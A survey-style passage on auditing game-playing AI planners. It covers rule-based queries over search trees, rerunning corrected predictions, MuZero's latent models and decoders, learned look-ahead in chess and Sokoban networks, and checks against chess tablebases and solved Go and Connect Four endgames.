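The developers then wrote a script to look for the health error in every search tree from six lost games. In four of the games, the agent had predicted a rise in base health just before its defeat, sometimes by more than 10%. The error was common in these losses, but the script didn't cover any wins, so the result doesn't show that the error caused them. The error may instead appear whenever the agent is already losing, because the agent usually won late in training and so saw few nearly destroyed bases then. Running the script on games that the agent won after nearly losing a base would help to distinguish these explanations.

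### From a finding to a query

*Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022) made such scripts easier to write. It adapted CHECKLIST, a method for testing language software in which a program generates thousands of test sentences from a template the tester writes. In the version for planners, the tester describes something that should never happen, and the system searches for it in a database of the agent's search trees. The database links each predicted state to the state and purchases that led to it, so a query can compare a predicted state with the one before it.

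| Type of rule | Example | What the query looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Static (one state) | A player can't have immortals without a building that produces them | Immortals above zero, immortal buildings at zero |
| Transition (a state and the next one) | A base can't regain health | Health after the purchases higher than before |
| Symmetry (a state and its altered copy) | Swapping the lanes shouldn't change the agent's overall chance of winning | A large difference between the two predictions |

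The agent never encountered lane-swapped states in play, so to test the symmetry rule, the system copies each stored state with the lanes swapped. It then runs the networks on the copy and stores the result next to the original. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes similar checks for chess, where swapping the two sides' pieces should reverse the sign of the evaluation. Rotating the board should leave the evaluation unchanged, but only if there are no pawns and neither side can still castle.

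The interface counts a query's matches at each choice point, and the user can then open a tree with the matching states highlighted. The developers tried it on one lost game with 29 choice points. The health of the opponent's top base rose in 26,540 of 103,520 predicted transitions, or about 26%. For the agent's own top base, the same query found 2,403 violations. The immortals rule matched 663 states, 611 of them at the last choice point, while the equivalent rule for banelings matched only two. Lam and colleagues suspect that the agent had too little experience with immortals, which cost more than banelings and which it rarely bought.

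Another query searched for damage to the opponent's base when the agent owned no buildings and so had no troops to cause it. It found 6,311 violations, all within the first five choice points. The developers had skipped this part of the game in 2021 because the win probabilities there were so similar. Running a query on every state takes very little compute, so an auditor doesn't have to guess where the faults are.

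There are fewer than 26,540 separate faults, because one error in the transition model can recur in thousands of similar branches. The violations also all come from a single loss by an agent that won 80–90% of its games. The violation percentage is uncertain too, because the paper reports that the largest tree had 1,227 transitions, and 29 trees of that size would contain only 35,583.

An auditor should also report how large each violation is, because a network that predicts a number will nearly always be slightly off. Lam and colleagues describe the 26,540 rises as non-trivial, but one example highlighted in the paper is a rise from 1,991 to 1,994 on a base with a maximum of 2,000. A tolerance that is too generous, however, can hide real faults. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing learned policies, warns that many rules of this kind find few faults because they cover trivial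 properties or define a violation too loosely.

### Rules written by newcomers

To see whether other people could use the method, Lam and colleagues recruited seven graduate students who had taken a reinforcement learning course but had never seen the game or the agent. After a 30-minute tutorial, the students spent the rest of a two-hour session writing rules. Of the 126 rules they wrote, 98 were sound, meaning that any violation is a real fault. Another 12 flagged suspicious cases, and 16 were invalid because the student had misunderstood something.

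About two-thirds of the usable rules were new, not variations on the examples the students had received. Many concerned wins and losses, such as that the agent can't win in the top lane if its base there has no health. The students worked very differently. One wrote 41 usable rules, mostly about the limits of a few quantities, while another wrote 13 that covered 10 of the 15 topics the researchers identified. An auditing team would therefore probably find more types of fault by asking several people than by asking one person for a longer list.

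About one rule in eight was invalid, so a long list of violations may only show that the tester misunderstood the game. Testers can guard against this by first running each query on states recorded from real games. If the real game breaks the rule, the rule is wrong. A rule that passes this check may still be invalid, because exceptions may be too rare to appear in the recorded games.

Some rules are valid only under certain conditions. *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (2026), which deals with learned simulators in science, proposes measuring both how badly a prediction violates a rule and how far the case lies outside the conditions where the rule holds. This would be useful in Tug of War for rules that swap the two players. The agent's state includes its own unspent money but doesn't directly show the opponent's, so the swapped state needs a number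 that the original state lacks. A mismatch could come from that missing number rather than the network.

### Does the fault change the action?

A sound rule identifies faults, but many faults have no effect on what the agent does. To find out whether a particular fault does, an auditor can correct the prediction, recompute the tree and compare the chosen actions.

Suppose the agent's bottom base has 200 health left. In this small example, the agent has two possible purchases, the opponent has two possible replies, and the search covers only one round. The table gives the evaluator's estimate of the agent's chance of winning from each predicted state.

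| Agent buys in | Opponent attacks top | Opponent attacks bottom | Minimax value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top lane | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Bottom lane | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.66 |

The agent buys in the top lane. But in the state with the value 0.74, the transition model has raised the bottom base's health from 200 to 420. The auditor changes the health back to 200, the maximum the rules allow, and runs the evaluator again. If the new estimate is 0.51, the top lane's minimax value drops to 0.51 and the agent switches to the bottom lane. If it is 0.70, the agent still buys in the top lane, and the fault made no difference to this decision. In a deeper tree, the auditor must also rerun the ranker and the transition model from the corrected state, because everything after that state depended on the wrong prediction.

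A health of 200 is possible, but the real game may have produced a different value. If the real game is available, it's better to play out the same purchases several times, run the evaluator on each result and average the estimates. Otherwise the auditor can try several legal health values. If the top lane remains the best choice even when the base has almost no health left, the fault is harmless in this decision.

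It also helps to correct the violations in a tree both one at a time and all together. If both purchases lead to inflated health, correcting only one might change the action even though correcting both would not.

The last step is to play both actions from the same state, because a different action isn't necessarily a better one. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes work in which a policy counts as having a bug only if another policy does better. Lam and colleagues warned that the faults they found could change the agent's evaluations, but they didn't recompute the trees to check.

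Min, Li and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on four simulated control and navigation tasks in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*. From each starting point, they ran 300 candidate action sequences in the simulator, then ranked them once by the model's predicted outcomes and once by the real ones. With one model on a block-pushing task, using the real outcomes raised the ranking's correlation with physical success from 0.19 to 0.63, so prediction errors had made the ranking worse. On a task with a cube, the ranking was nearly useless even with the real outcomes, so the scoring method was at fault. The same comparison could show whether the transition model or the evaluator caused the suspicious jump in the example with one extra marine.

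Min and colleagues also divided the prediction error into a part shared by all the candidate actions and a part that differed between them. The shared part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task, yet in six of those 14, correcting only the differences improved the choice of actions more than correcting only the shared part. Similarly, if the transition model added 100 health to the opponent's base after every purchase, the query would find thousands of health violations, but the planner might still rank the purchases in the same order. In a separate test with another model, however, correcting the shared part helped more on two tasks.

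Which parts of a state a model gets wrong can matter far more than the size of its total error. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) built a small grid world in which an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Two transition models had total errors within 1% of each other, but the planner reached the goal 97% of the time with the first and 37% with the second. The first model's errors were all in irrelevant details, while most of the second's were in relevant ones such as the positions of the agent and the key. The second model's errors harmed planning more when the planner searched deeper, because each prediction was the starting point for the next.

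Deeper search can also make faults disappear. *Beyond Accuracy* mentions earlier tests of chess engines in which symmetry violations vanished beyond a certain depth in each position. This difference probably arises because chess engines use the exact rules to produce future positions, so looking further ahead doesn't add prediction errors.

A search can select for a model's errors, because it favors actions whose results the model overestimates. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, studied planners that improve a sequence of actions over many rounds. On one navigation task, the plan succeeded 56% of the time after 11 rounds but only 39% after 30, even though its predicted result kept improving. The final predicted states nearly all looked realistic, so a static rule would probably have missed the problem. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer the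 action between each pair of consecutive predicted states, and penalized plans whose actions didn't match the inferred ones. This check works much like a transition rule, but is learned. With the penalty, success rose to 76% without changing the prediction model.

### Transition models written as code

Some recent planners replace the transition network with an ordinary program. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the rules of a game and five recorded plays of it, and asked it to write the game's logic in Python. Their system turned every recorded transition into a test and sent any failures back to the language model for repair. A tree search then used the finished program to choose moves. This agent matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that chose its moves directly, in nine of ten games. But in the card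 game gin rummy, the program still got more than a fifth of new transitions wrong after 500 calls to the language model.

Unlike CHECKLIST rules, these tests compare each prediction with a known answer, so they catch ones that are possible but wrong. But they cover only situations that occur in the recordings. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows how much this can matter in a small chess-like game with an added rule that the player with more pieces wins if nobody has won after 100 turns. The rule decided only 2.5% of random games, but skilled play reaches the turn limit much more often.

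The chance that 40 recorded random games all miss this rule is about 36%, by the same formula as for random samples of choice points. If they do, a program that ignores the rule could pass every test. To isolate the effect of one missing rule, Aguilar Martín wrote a program without it by hand. A planner using that program scored 40.4% against an opponent with the correct rules, while a planner with the correct rules scored 49.5%. Programs written by a language model that lacked the rule but passed all their tests did worse, at 34.5%.

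Aguilar Martín also proves that a faulty model can lower the score by at most the probability that the search gets at least one wrong prediction from it during a game. The states most worth testing are therefore the ones the planner searches. CHECKLIST already tests these, because its database contains the agent's own search trees.

*One Life to Learn* (2025) tests decisions more directly by checking whether the plan that does better in a learned model also does better in the real environment. The model identified the better of two plans in all three scenarios. Random guessing would achieve this one time in eight, so an audit would need many more pairs of plans.

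Planning with a bad transition model can be worse than having no model. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), a planner scored 7.5 with a verified program, the same as with the real environment. When a language model predicted each next state instead, the planner scored 0.0, below a rule of thumb (5.0) and random actions (3.8). Some of the language model's replies weren't readable as states, so wrong predictions may explain only part of the low score.

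### Repairing what the tests find

Lam and colleagues recommended training the agent more in situations where its bases have little health, and adding training data to teach the network that the lanes are independent. They did not retrain the agent in either study or measure whether these changes would improve its play.

In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a model on 210 visual tasks and found that its errors occurred mostly in situations with little training data. They also used signals that predict these errors to decide what new data to collect, and could adapt the model to an unfamiliar environment with as few as 50 real trajectories.

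Some evidence that training on failures improves behaviour comes from policies that act without a planner. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (2022) reports an experiment that used states where tests had failed as starting points for further training. The highest-reward policy from each of ten runs was compared with its normally trained counterpart, and it earned more reward in nine runs and had fewer bugs in seven. The evidence for planners is less certain. Wang and colleagues gave more weight to key pickups and door openings when training the transition model, and success rose from 75% to 79%, which is within the margin of error.

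A designer can also enforce a rule while the agent is running. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) extracted rules from policies for Pac-Man and simulated driving, then extended them by symmetry. For example, a policy that had learned not to walk into a wall to the north should avoid walls in the other directions too. The paper counted a set of rules as revealing a weakness only if enforcing it significantly raised the reward, which happened for 5–16% of the sets, depending on the environment. Enforcing a selection of the successful sets raised the average reward in all 11 environments, by a larger amount than twice as much training did.

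The equivalent in Tug of War would be to cap each base's predicted health at its previous value. That might improve some decisions, but the health query would then return nothing even if the network still underestimated the damage. The auditor should keep running the query on the network's original output and compare the capped predictions with what happens in real games.

Repairing a program that a language model wrote may require a different approach. Aguilar Martín gave the model 54 real examples of the missing rule in action, but it didn't infer the rule. When the written instructions included the rule, the model implemented it correctly on the first attempt, and the resulting planner scored 53% over 40 games, about level with its opponent.

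## Planners whose predicted states people cannot read

People can use a rule such as "bases never regain health" to test a planner only if its predicted states list the health of each base. MuZero learns its own transition model and predicts unlabelled latent states. An interface can still show the prior, search value and visit count of every action in the tree, but not the situation in which MuZero is considering that action.

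### Planning without a picture of the future

MuZero has three networks. A representation network turns recent observations, such as the last 32 frames of a video game, into a latent state. The transition model takes a latent state and an action, and returns the next latent state and the expected reward. A prediction network turns any latent state into priors and a raw value. During a search, MuZero computes the root's latent state from real observations and all deeper states by applying the transition model repeatedly.

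In 2019, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained these networks on stretches of recorded play. From the start of each stretch, they ran the transition model through the next five actions the program had taken. At each step, they compared the predicted reward with the real one, the raw value with how the game later went, and the priors with the visit shares from the search at that point. They adjusted all three networks together to reduce these errors.

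Training never compares a latent state with the scene it represents. DeepMind left this comparison out on purpose, so that the model wouldn't have to store details irrelevant to planning. The latent states can omit a game's background scenery without penalty, and they needn't represent a ball or a stone in any recognizable form.

MuZero's log also needs to include the predicted reward for each action and the range of values in the tree. Atari scores have no fixed limits, so the program rescales search values to between 0 and 1, using the smallest and largest values found so far. If two actions are worth 310 and 312 points in a tree that ranges from 300 to 320, their scaled values are 0.50 and 0.60. If a simulation through a third action then returns a value of 220, the scaled values become 0.90 and 0.92. The gap between them shrinks from 0.10 to 0.02, although neither action's estimate has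 changed.

### Comparing predictions with what really happens

de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, trained small versions of MuZero on MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They gave the latent state only four numbers, so that they could plot most of its variation in three dimensions. Then they plotted one successful run in two ways. For one path, they encoded every real observation. For the other, they encoded only the first observation and let the transition model predict the rest. The two paths should ideally coincide, but the predicted one went off into a completely different region. The same thing happened in repeated experiments.

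The plot doesn't show that the predictions were bad, because the prediction network might produce the same priors and values from both regions, and training requires nothing more. In a separate test, de Vries and colleagues let the agents see the real state only at intervals. All of them still solved the task with ten steps between observations, although they had trained on predictions only three steps ahead. One version, trained with an extra penalty that pulled the predicted latent states towards the encoded ones, still solved it with 200 steps between observations. These results come from a single run of each version.

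Comparing what the model predicts from its latent states is more informative than comparing the latent states themselves. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, did this with rewards in Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. They added up the rewards that the model predicted for a sequence of actions and subtracted the total reward that the real environment gave for the same actions. If the model predicts that a pole will stay up for eight more steps, at one point each, but it falls after five, the error is about three points.

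The errors were close to zero over short horizons and grew steadily over longer ones, even for actions the agent would normally choose. He and his colleagues also tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two games. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the error tended to be.

Forcing the search to explore a neglected move is one of the most useful reruns, but the result is harder to interpret for MuZero than for KataGo. KataGo computes the next positions from the rules of the game, so they are correct even after a neglected move. MuZero relies on a learned transition model, which is probably least accurate for actions with a low prior. A poor search value may therefore mean that the action is bad, or that the model never learned where it leads. The auditor has to play the action in the real environment to find out which.

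Giving every action an equal prior carries the same risk. He et al. did this and replaced the value network with random play inside the model. The search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It had some success in Cart Pole, but far less than the same search using the real environment. With the learned priors restored, searching beat following the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. The priors seem to keep the search where the model is accurate. A full MuZero also has its value network, so these failures show the limits of the transition model, not of the whole planner.

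Comparing predictions with the real environment requires the auditor to be able to return to the same state. The reward error can also be small just because no reward occurred during the steps tested. He et al. suspect that their five-step test in Breakout was too short to reveal some differences. An auditor can learn more from each replay by encoding the real observation after every action and comparing the resulting priors and raw value with those in the tree.

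### What a decoder adds

A decoder is a network that turns a latent state back into a picture. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained decoders together with small MuZero agents for five games. They also varied the number of simulations per move to see whether larger searches helped.

| Game | What the decoder drew | Play with very large searches |
|---|---|---|
| Go (9×9) | Correct stones, blurry by 20 steps ahead | Stronger |
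| Gomoku | Mostly correct stones, some blurry extras | Stronger |
| Pong | A blurry ball | Unchanged |
| Breakout | No ball | Weaker |
| Ms. Pacman | Unclear moving figures | Weaker |

In Gomoku, where five stones in a row win, Guei and colleagues decoded the states in a search tree into board images. The images were sharp for legal positions but blurred when the search placed a stone on an occupied point or continued after a win. In one branch, White completed a row after Black had already won, but the value still favoured Black. Across 500 games, the values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end. In Tug of War, a similar mistake could make a lost game look winnable, but the impossible states did little harm in Gomoku because MuZero is trained to keep predicting the same result once a game is over.

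The study also tested whether averaging makes up for a poor transition model. In Go, averages over 15 or 30 predicted states were much more accurate than single predictions, probably because the errors partly cancelled. In Pong, averaging made no difference, which suggests that the errors mostly fell in one direction. Errors like these may be why a larger search can't always make up for a poor model.

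A decoder can leave out something that the planner uses, so a blurry picture is weak evidence of a bad plan. The Breakout agent averaged about 359 points, which would be very hard without some information about the ball. All its priors and values come from the latent state, so the latent state probably contained that information even though the decoded pictures didn't show the ball. The ball covers very few pixels, so omitting it adds little to the decoder's error. When Guei and colleagues gave the decoder more weight in training, the Breakout pictures generally became more accurate, but the agent's scores showed no clear trend.

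A decoder can also draw things that aren't there. On unfamiliar positions, the Go and Gomoku decoders added blurry stones. A sharper decoder might be more misleading, since it could fill a gap with whatever usually appears in that part of the board.

Training a decoder along with the planner also changes the planner. Guei and colleagues and *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) both report that the effect on play is small. The 2020 paper also found that the added training made the model's predictions more faithful, which is a good reason for a designer to include a decoder from the start. An auditor of an existing system should freeze its networks and train the decoder afterwards, even though the pictures may be worse.

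Even a perfect reconstruction of the board might not capture everything in a latent state. MuZero slightly outperformed AlphaZero in Go with a smaller network, 16 blocks instead of 20. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the search tree may store the results of earlier computation, and that each use of the transition model may deepen the analysis of the position. If so, a latent state contains unfinished calculations as well as the board position.

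### Look-ahead inside a chess network

Lc0 uses the exact rules of chess, so every position in its tree is readable. But some of its planning happens inside its neural network, before the tree receives any numbers. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies one of Lc0's networks without any search. The network is a 15-layer transformer that keeps separate activations (internal numbers) for each of the 64 squares. Attention heads pass information between the squares.

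The researchers collected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, the activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though the rook isn't there yet.

To test this, they changed the position slightly, such as by adding or removing a piece, so that the best move was different. They ran the network on both versions, then used activation patching, which meant copying the activations for a single square from the altered run into the original one. If the probability of the correct move falls, the activations on that square contained information the network needed. They also switched off selected attention weights, which control how much information one square receives from another.

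| Intervention | Effect on the correct first move |
|---|---|
| Patch the square of the player's follow-up move | A 50% probability would fall to 13% on average |
| Patch the most influential of the other squares | A 50% probability would fall to about 37% on average |
| Switch off one weight, from the follow-up square to the first move's square | In over 10% of puzzles, 50% would fall below 18% |
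| Block the follow-up square in heads that match the moving piece | In 60% of puzzles, 50% would fall to 18% or less |

The "other squares" exclude the first move's destination and the square the researchers altered. The third result is striking because the network has about 1.5 million attention weights, and switching off the other 4,095 in the same head had a much smaller effect. Jenner and colleagues also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the follow-up move from the activations. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

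They chose puzzles that were likely to require look-ahead, so the results don't show how often the network uses it in ordinary positions. Cruz's *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) found signs of look-ahead up to the player's fourth move in a line, though the evidence for the fourth move was weak. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two good first moves. Disrupting the follow-up to one move often made the network favour the other, as expected if it compares both lines. But the effects varied greatly with the pattern of moves, and Cruz couldn't rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

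### Plans in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a Sokoban agent with no search tree and no separate transition model. The agent's network runs its layers several times before each action.

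Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. The researchers could steer the agent's behaviour by altering these internal plans.

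In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found a way to read such plans without probes. Their version of the network has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. In 59 of them, high numbers mark squares from which the agent or a box will later move in a particular direction. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Some weights between channels shift a planned move to the next square, so they act as part of a transition model. Negative numbers spread back from obstacles and erase routes that don't work.

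A display of this agent would show action probabilities and a value estimate but no search tree, because nobody built one into it. An auditor might easily mistake that for evidence that the agent doesn't plan. Taufeeque and colleagues' account of the agent is unusually detailed but incomplete, because they couldn't label 21 of the channels.

### How much of the computation the tree holds

Lc0's log can faithfully record its search, including the positions it visited and the values it averaged, but not how the network arrived at each prior and value. The network computes about 1.5 million attention weights per position, or around 1.2 billion in a search of 800 positions, while the log keeps perhaps a few dozen numbers per position.

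An auditor should treat the tree's depth as only a minimum for how far ahead the planner looked, because the network may have computed several more moves ahead from the last position. A high prior on an action with few visits may reflect a precise calculation or just a pattern learned in training, and a low prior is ambiguous too.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found a clear example in the same chess network. They worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first, but the final output ranked another move first. The winning move's median prior fell from 0.26 one layer before the final output to 0.16 in the final output.

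Sandmann and colleagues still found signs of look-ahead when they repeated Jenner's tests, but a display would show only the 0.16, and an auditor would probably assume that the network had missed the tactic. The later layers had shifted towards safer moves, while 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice. Adjusting the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of these puzzles.

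### Can the displayed numbers predict failures anyway?

One could reply that auditors don't need to see the rest of the computation if they can tell from the displayed numbers when a decision is likely to be wrong. No one has a complete account of any of these networks, so requiring one would rule out every audit possible today.

The forgotten chess solutions support this reply well. In 97.0% of them, the network's raw value was higher after the winning move than after the move with the highest prior. An auditor could have spotted the conflict by comparing priors with raw values, without looking inside the network. A modest search also corrected most of the errors.

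| Search budget (positions) | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning move played | 0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |

MuZero's priors are useful warnings too, since low ones tend to mark the actions whose consequences the model predicts badly.

But a useful warning sign must also give few false alarms, and Sandmann and colleagues don't report how often the raw value disagrees with a prior that is right. If it does so in 5% of sound decisions, and 1% of all decisions contain this kind of error, then a check that catches 97% of the errors would be right in only about one alarm out of six. Anyone who relies on the displayed numbers needs to measure how often the check catches errors and how often it raises false alarms, on positions like the ones under audit.

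Internal evidence is also more useful for repairs. A longer search corrects one decision at a time, whereas the adjustment against excessive caution raised the network's success on 10,000 general puzzles from 88.6% to about 92.4% without any search. However, the adjusted network failed 129 puzzles that it had previously solved.

The reply is weakest where all the displayed numbers are wrong together. In 49 of the 8,648 puzzles, a search with the settings used in training still didn't favour the winning move. In most of these, the raw value estimate for the position after that move was a loss, so the search gave the move few visits. The display would show a low prior, a low value and a low visit count. An intermediate layer had ranked the right move first, so a layer-by-layer display could have raised a doubt. It would also have raised doubts about many correct choices, because the second-to-last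 layer ranks a wrong move first on 23% of the puzzles that the full network solves.

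## Comparing displayed values with known answers

Because every puzzle came with a known solution, Sandmann and colleagues could tell that Lc0's final output was wrong. Exact solutions also exist for chess endgames with up to seven pieces, Connect Four and some Go endgames. In these positions, an auditor can look up the true result of each action instead of relying on another estimate from the same network.

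A solved position allows separate scores for four parts of the display.

| Part of the display | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Priors | Whether the top action keeps the best possible result, and the total prior of all actions that do |
| Raw value | Its distance from the true result |
| Search value | The same distance, after the search |
| Final choice | Whether it keeps the best possible result |

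A score for how accurate a network's values are can't replace a score for how well they rank actions. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, point out that a network whose values were all wrong by the same amount would look inaccurate but could still lead to the best action every time. A tiny error can also reverse the order of two actions with similar values.

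### Leela Chess Zero and the endgame tablebases

An endgame tablebase is a database that gives the result of every move under perfect play. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) compared Lc0's moves with three- and four-piece tablebases. It tested a strong network and one from early in training, each with and without a search of 400 simulations. A move counted as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so a slow win was still correct.

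With three pieces, the strong network and search made no mistakes. These are the totals for the 20.6 million four-piece positions.

| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with search |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 2,061,880 (10.0%) | 171,936 (0.83%) |
| Strong | 47,581 (0.23%) | 714 (0.003%) |

Search produced a net reduction of 98.5% in the strong network's mistakes. The remaining 714 may include positions where search replaced the network's correct move with a wrong one. An auditor should count how often search corrected a choice and how often it spoiled one. Haque and colleagues report only the totals, but they describe examples of both. Each row below compares a winning move, whose true value is 1, with a move that only draws, whose true value is 0, on a scale from −1 to 1.

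| Win or draw | Priors | Raw values | What the search chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qg1 or Qa1 | 0.097 or 0.107 | 0.35 or 0.01 | The win, after a few simulations |
| Kd3 or Kc3 | 0.284 or 0.323 | 0.85 or 0.91 | The draw, until about 12,000 simulations |
| Kb5 or Kd6 | 0.073 or 0.070 | 0.27 or 0.28 | The draw at first, then the win |
| d4 or Kb3 | 0.356 or 0.348 | 0.11 or 0.15 | The draw up to 1,600 simulations, the win from 2,700 |

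In the positions where Kb5 and d4 were the winning moves, the network alone would have played them, but a small search chose drawing moves instead. The raw values were higher for the drawing moves, and the search relied on those values until it had looked further ahead. The search value for d4 jumped at about 2,200 simulations, when the tree was deep enough to confirm the win.

However, the network ranked the correct move first by only 0.003 for Kb5 and 0.008 for d4. A score based only on the top move would give it full credit in both cases, while the total prior on winning moves would show how uncertain it was. The raw value of Qg1 also needs two scores, because 0.35 ranks the move correctly but is far below its true value of 1.

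*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, a 2023 follow-up by Sadmine, Husna and Müller, added a sample of five-piece endgames. Without search, Lc0 missed the win in 1.1% of winning positions with a queen and rook against a pawn. It also made mistakes in about 1% of positions with a queen against a rook, compared with 0.25% for the strong network in the earlier study. The 2023 paper gives Lc0's version but not the network file, so readers can't tell whether a different network caused the increase.

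### KataGo on solved Go endgames

Go has no tablebases, but a program can solve some endgames exactly. It finds stones that can't be captured, uses them to divide the board into independent areas, works out the possible sequences in each area and combines the results. In 2024, University of Alberta researchers used such a solver to test KataGo. *Analysing KATAGO* (Husna and Müller, 2025) describes the study, and *Analyzing KataGo* (Husna, 2024) gives a longer account.

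The test set began with 22 difficult problems from a 1994 book, all of which White can win by half a point. It also included 22 modified versions with clearer boundaries between the areas. More positions came from perfect games that the solver played from nine of the modified problems and from simplified versions of a problem called C.11. KataGo was tested with a strong 18-block network from 2022 and a weak 6-block one. Its choices varied, so the results are averages of five runs.

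The table shows how often KataGo chose a winning move.

| Positions | Weak network | Weak, 100 visits | Strong network | Strong, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 original problems | 40.0% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| 22 modified problems | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| 126 from perfect games | 78.4% | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| 371 from simplified C.11 | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

Most of the original and modified problems have only one or two winning moves, while the other positions often have four to ten. A success rate therefore needs a baseline, such as how often a random move in the contested areas would win.

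Measured accuracy also depends on which answers count as correct. In positions with a single best type of move, the solver can distinguish that move from others that also win. On the simplified C.11 positions of this kind, the strong network with 100 visits always found a winning move but found the best one only 73.8% of the time. KataGo seems to be better at finding a way to win than at judging small differences between moves.

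Small error rates also add up over a game. In matches against the solver, KataGo kept its win in 109 of 120 games that started from perfect-game positions, or 90.8%. A player that finds a winning move 98.3% of the time would keep a win through six moves in about 90% of games. (The thesis gives KataGo's budget in these matches as 100 visits per move, the paper as 500.)

More search didn't always help. Husna and Müller doubled the search budget ten times, to 102,400 visits. The weak network's success rate rose to about 60% on the original and modified problems. The strong network's rate rose and then fell, although with 22 problems in a set, one changed answer moves the rate by 4.5 percentage points.

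KataGo failed to solve problem C.3, where White's only winning move is K1. It chose J13, E5 or F11, depending on the search budget. J13 started with a high prior, but the search favoured it less as it continued. F11 started with a low prior but had almost all the visits after 25,600 visits. K1's win rate rose and then fell again. Every move had a win rate and lower confidence bound below 0.4, although White had a forced win.

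In the modified version of C.11, KataGo made the opposite error. White has four winning moves, but KataGo also gave high win rates to losing ones. After about 1,600 visits it began to choose P9, a winning move, but in longer searches it switched to C5, which loses. By then, the confidence bounds of all the moves were almost the same. The bound for C5 was high, as can happen when a network overrates a whole branch.

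Husna and Müller suggest measuring win-rate errors separately for winning and losing moves. If both groups have similar win rates, as in C.11, the program can't tell them apart, even if it happens to choose a winning move. A score based only on final choices would miss this problem.

These percentages come from one kind of endgame and a 2022 network. The KataGo project has since released stronger networks, so anyone auditing a current version would need to rerun the positions.

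### Measurements from 2026

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) compares a small AlphaZero-style program trained on Connect Four with a perfect solver. The program chose one of the solver's best moves 78.5% of the time in full games, but only 58.9% of the time in 56 randomly generated positions. It made at least one mistake in each of its 60 games. The solver ranks faster wins above slower ones, so some of these mistakes may not have changed the result.

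They then trained another version with extra hints from the solver. In Chomp, a game in which players take turns biting pieces off a rectangular board, this version played all 60 test games on a 10-by-11 board perfectly. On random positions from the same board, it found a best move only 82.9% of the time. An audit should therefore include positions that the planner doesn't normally reach, and shouldn't reuse positions whose answers the developers used in training.

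Boige and colleagues compared AlphaZero with a simpler method on Connect Four and 7-by-7 Hex. The simpler method uses no tree search in training, and its raw value is trained to match the best value among the positions one move ahead instead of the final result of the game. The simpler method's values were more accurate in both games, even when AlphaZero used 512 simulations per move. But AlphaZero did slightly better in direct matches of Connect Four, because its search made up for its less accurate values.

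Boige and colleagues also ran AlphaZero's search with its own priors but the other network's values. This hybrid made fewer errors at every search budget tested, which shows that the original values caused some of AlphaZero's mistakes.

### Checking predictions without an exact answer

Most positions in a full game of Go or chess have no known solution, so an auditor could use a much longer search as the reference. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a search with 600 visits chose the same move as one with 10,000 visits in 72.4% of positions. Agreement shows only that the longer search didn't change the move, which could still be wrong. On C.3, KataGo's longest searches settled on a losing move.

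Human analysis isn't always a safe reference either. For decades, most analysts of Go on a 7-by-7 board agreed that Black should win by nine points under Japanese rules. KataGo Opening Books' *7x7 Highlights and Discoveries* (2021) describes a move for White that probably reduces the margin to eight. An auditor who used the old result would have marked KataGo's better analysis as a mistake. The new result hasn't been proved, and KataGo misjudged some of the positions until a larger analysis corrected it.

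Game results can also show whether the planner's predictions are calibrated overall, though not whether a single prediction of 70% was right. The auditor records one prediction from each of many games, groups similar predictions and compares each group's average with the share of those games that were won. Using several positions from one game would count the same result more than once.

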